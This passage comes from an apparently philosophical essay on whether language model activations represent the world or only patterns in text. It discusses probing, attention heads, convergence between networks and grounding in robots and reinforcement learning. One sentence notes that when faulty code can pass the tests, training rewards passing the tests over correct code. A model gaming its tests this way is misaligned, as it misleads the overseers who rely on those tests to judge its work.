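Williams warns against concluding that these models represent colours or places. A match between a model's activations and the world may be a coincidence or a by-product of some other match. People use "turquoise" and "cyan" in similar contexts, so a model's activations could match the colours only because they match the way people use the words. Following Shea, he asks whether the model's later processing responds to the relations among its activations, and whether the match between those relations and the world explains the model's success.

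A 2024 study by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick provides some evidence on whether later processing responds to such relations. They studied models that answered questions about capitals, and found that certain layers add a particular vector to the activations, which changes the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector in other runs, it changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". Adding the vector often raised the right city's rank without making it the top answer, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect. Williams takes this as a hint that some models use a fixed relation between the vectors for countries and those for capitals, although the experiment didn't test that mechanism directly.

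A 2023 study by Yida Chen and colleagues comes closer to testing whether a match with the world explains a model's success. They found the directions in two models' activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude, then moved the activations for a city away from its true position. The models became much worse at naming the country the city was in. Moving the activations towards the true position helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already close to their best.

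Williams has two objections to treating this as proof. First, Chen and colleagues altered only the match with real geography, so they can't show that it matters more than a match with patterns of words. Second, they scored the models by whether each answer was true. Both models had learned only by predicting text, so by Williams's account of what such models are trained to do, the right measure was how probable the text made each answer.

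He proposes changing a model's activations in two ways, one to make them match the actual pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and the other to make them match the pairs of names that most often occur together. These pairs can differ, since "Australia" may occur with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". The change that improves the model's performance more would show which match the model relies on.

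This experiment would be useful, but it should address a stronger rival explanation. A language model responds to the whole context, and most writers follow "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". A model could therefore prefer the true capitals just by tracking what people say about capitals. To test whether it tracks truth or common opinion, researchers would need facts that most writers get wrong. They would also need to compare models before and after preference tuning, since pretraining and preference tuning may reward different answers.

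### Operations that use relations

Whether a model can use relations among its activations also depends on its design, as Fintan Mallory argues in a summary of his paper *Formats of representation in large language models*. Transformers contain *attention heads*, which decide how much to draw on each earlier token. An attention head computes one vector *q* for the current token and a vector *k* for each token it might draw on, then combines them as

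*q*₁*k*₁ + *q*₂*k*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*k*ₙ.

The head draws more on a token when the dot product of *q* and that token's *k* is larger. If *q* is (2, 1), for example, a token with *k* = (1, 1) scores 3 and a token with *k* = (1, −1) scores 1. The next step in the computation therefore depends on a relation between vectors, not just on each vector separately.

Older recurrent networks read a text one token at a time and compress what they have read into a single vector. Mallory says they have no operation for computing relations between the vectors for different words. Mikolov and colleagues found the relation between "king" and "queen" in a recurrent network. If Mallory is right, that network contained the match but had no way to exploit it, and the researchers did the arithmetic themselves.

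Mallory distinguishes *analogue* representation, in which relations among the vehicles mirror relations among the things they stand for, from *structural* representation, in which some operation also uses those relations. Other representations in the same model may be purely nominal, such as the arbitrary numbers some systems assign to tokens. He also accepts that a structural match, contrary to its usual definition, does not require the vehicles and the things they represent to pair up one to one, because two different states can stand for the same thing.

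Looking only for maps would therefore be a mistake. A list of coordinates represents where towns are, even though the positions of its entries on the page are unrelated to the positions of the towns. Similarly, a model could represent the structure of a country without any matching structure among its activations.

Attention heads show that transformers can compare vectors, but not that any transformer uses the distance between its states for Paris and Rome as a measure of the distance between the cities. So they also don't settle what the relations between states are about.

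### Agreement among theories and among models

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein try to avoid choosing one theory of content by arguing that language models meet the conditions of several leading theories of representation. Probes show that activations carry information about the world, as informational theories require. Research on the models' internal "world models" suggests that the models can reason effectively about the world. The activations also mirror the structure of what they are about, as structural theories require. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that there is strong evidence that activations can refer to things and be true or false.

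The strategy is sensible, because someone who doesn't know which theory is right should be more confident in a conclusion that all of them support. But the theories have to support the same content. An activation can carry information about both Warsaw and what people write about Warsaw, and its relations to other activations can match both Polish geography and patterns in Polish travel guides. Passing several tests makes it more likely that the activation represents something, but it is evidence for Warsaw over text about Warsaw only if at least one of the tests can distinguish them.

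In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that different networks are coming to represent the world in the same way because they are all approximating one underlying reality. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Two networks agree if, for example, each gives similar activations for a beagle and a terrier but very different ones for a teapot, even if one network's activations look nothing like the other's. Huh and colleagues found that this agreement tends to increase as networks get larger and better, even between image networks and text networks.

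Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren reply in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that such agreement can't show what the networks' states are about, because it doesn't solve the disjunction problem. If states in two networks have the same mixture of causes, comparing them won't reveal which of those causes the states represent. Landau and Keren accept a weaker reading of the hypothesis: that the networks may be converging on a shared statistical model of whatever produced their data.

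That agreement could also arise because both networks have learned how people sort things. Language models learn from what people write, and image models learn from pictures people chose to take, often with captions people wrote. Agreement between text and images is still better evidence that the models' states are about the world than agreement between two language models, since a camera records a dog's shape whatever the photographer believes. But pictures of dogs and sentences about dogs differ in so many ways that it's hard to say which shared cause produced the match.

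The measurements are uncertain. Landau and Keren describe a 2026 paper in which Gröger and colleagues proved that accidental correlations are more likely in larger networks. When they corrected for this, many of the earlier signs of agreement between networks disappeared. Some local agreement remained, which Gröger and colleagues call an "Aristotelian" result. It may reflect structures useful for particular tasks, and it doesn't require networks to converge on a complete picture of reality.

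### Systems that learn from outcomes

If the dispute is over what training rewards, a system whose rewards depend on events outside text might get a different verdict. Having a camera or a body isn't enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, has referential grounding, because its training rewarded only correct matches. They also doubt that a body adds such grounding in SayCan, a robot system in which a language model breaks a request into steps and a separate controller carries them out. If someone told the robot that they had spilled a drink, it might look for a sponge. But the robot's successes and failures never changed the language model's weights, so working with a robot gave the model's states no new content.

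Other robots learn in a way that connects their states more closely with action. The developers of RT-2 took a network that already handled images and text and trained it to produce movements. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière add Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series models. These models learn from images, language, the robot's sense of its own position, and records of movement. Coelho Mollo and Millière think at least some states in such systems persist because they help the robot bring about a result in the world.

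How far this is true depends on the training. If a robot learns by copying recorded movements, its error is the difference between its movements and the recorded ones. The driving network learned this way, so its working unit could be about a wet road or about what a careful driver would do. If the recorded drivers had wrongly feared dark asphalt, copying their reaction to it would have reduced the network's error. A car that learned by trial and error and lost points whenever it skidded would gain nothing from reacting that way. Its training would favour a state that tracked slippery roads, whatever drivers believed.

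Games show the same contrast. The Othello model's errors were wrong predictions about lists of moves. A program that learned by playing and was rewarded for winning would lose games if its internal board were wrong. That internal board would have a function connected with the game's outcome, even if the game existed only in a computer.

Developers also train language models by reinforcement on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. Suppose a model's internal state leads it to write code as if a file were present when somebody has deleted it. The code that opens the file will fail, even if everyone involved believes the file is there. The argument that fine-tuning redirects states towards human beliefs is about texts and human ratings, so it doesn't apply directly to this case. People still write the tests, though, and if faulty code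 can pass them, training selects for passing the tests rather than for correct code. The reward also concerns files and programs, so it may give a model states about those things without changing what its states for "Warsaw" are about. Whether a state is about the world or only about text can therefore differ from one state to another in the same model.

In a comment on the 2026 post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how any of this differs from a PID controller, a common device that can hold an oven at a set temperature. The controller responds to how far off the temperature is, how long it has been off and how fast it is changing. Engineers also tune such controllers until they work. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller's states are about temperature, as Shea's theory seems to imply for a thermostat. Accepting this wouldn't undermine their view, since they don't claim that having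 such states amounts to understanding. But it would make their conclusion more modest than it may sound, because a language model's state could then be about Warsaw in the same minimal sense that the controller's state is about the oven.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also ask what does the representing when a language model works as an agent, using tools and storing notes over many steps. Suppose an agent writes in a file that a test has failed and reads the note an hour later. The content could belong to the model's activations, the file, or the whole system over that hour. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may get their content through different histories. The note might get its content from the way people use English, while an activation that leads the agent to open the file might get its content from training on tasks.

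They also take seriously the possibility that a model's states are about the world but don't correspond to human concepts. Training favours whatever distinctions reduce error or earn rewards, and people may not draw the same ones. For example, a state that tracked one of the nameless divisions of the eight street scenes could be useful to a car. A researcher who trained probes only for wetness, brightness and crowds might find a rough correlation with one of these, or nothing, and miss what the state was about.
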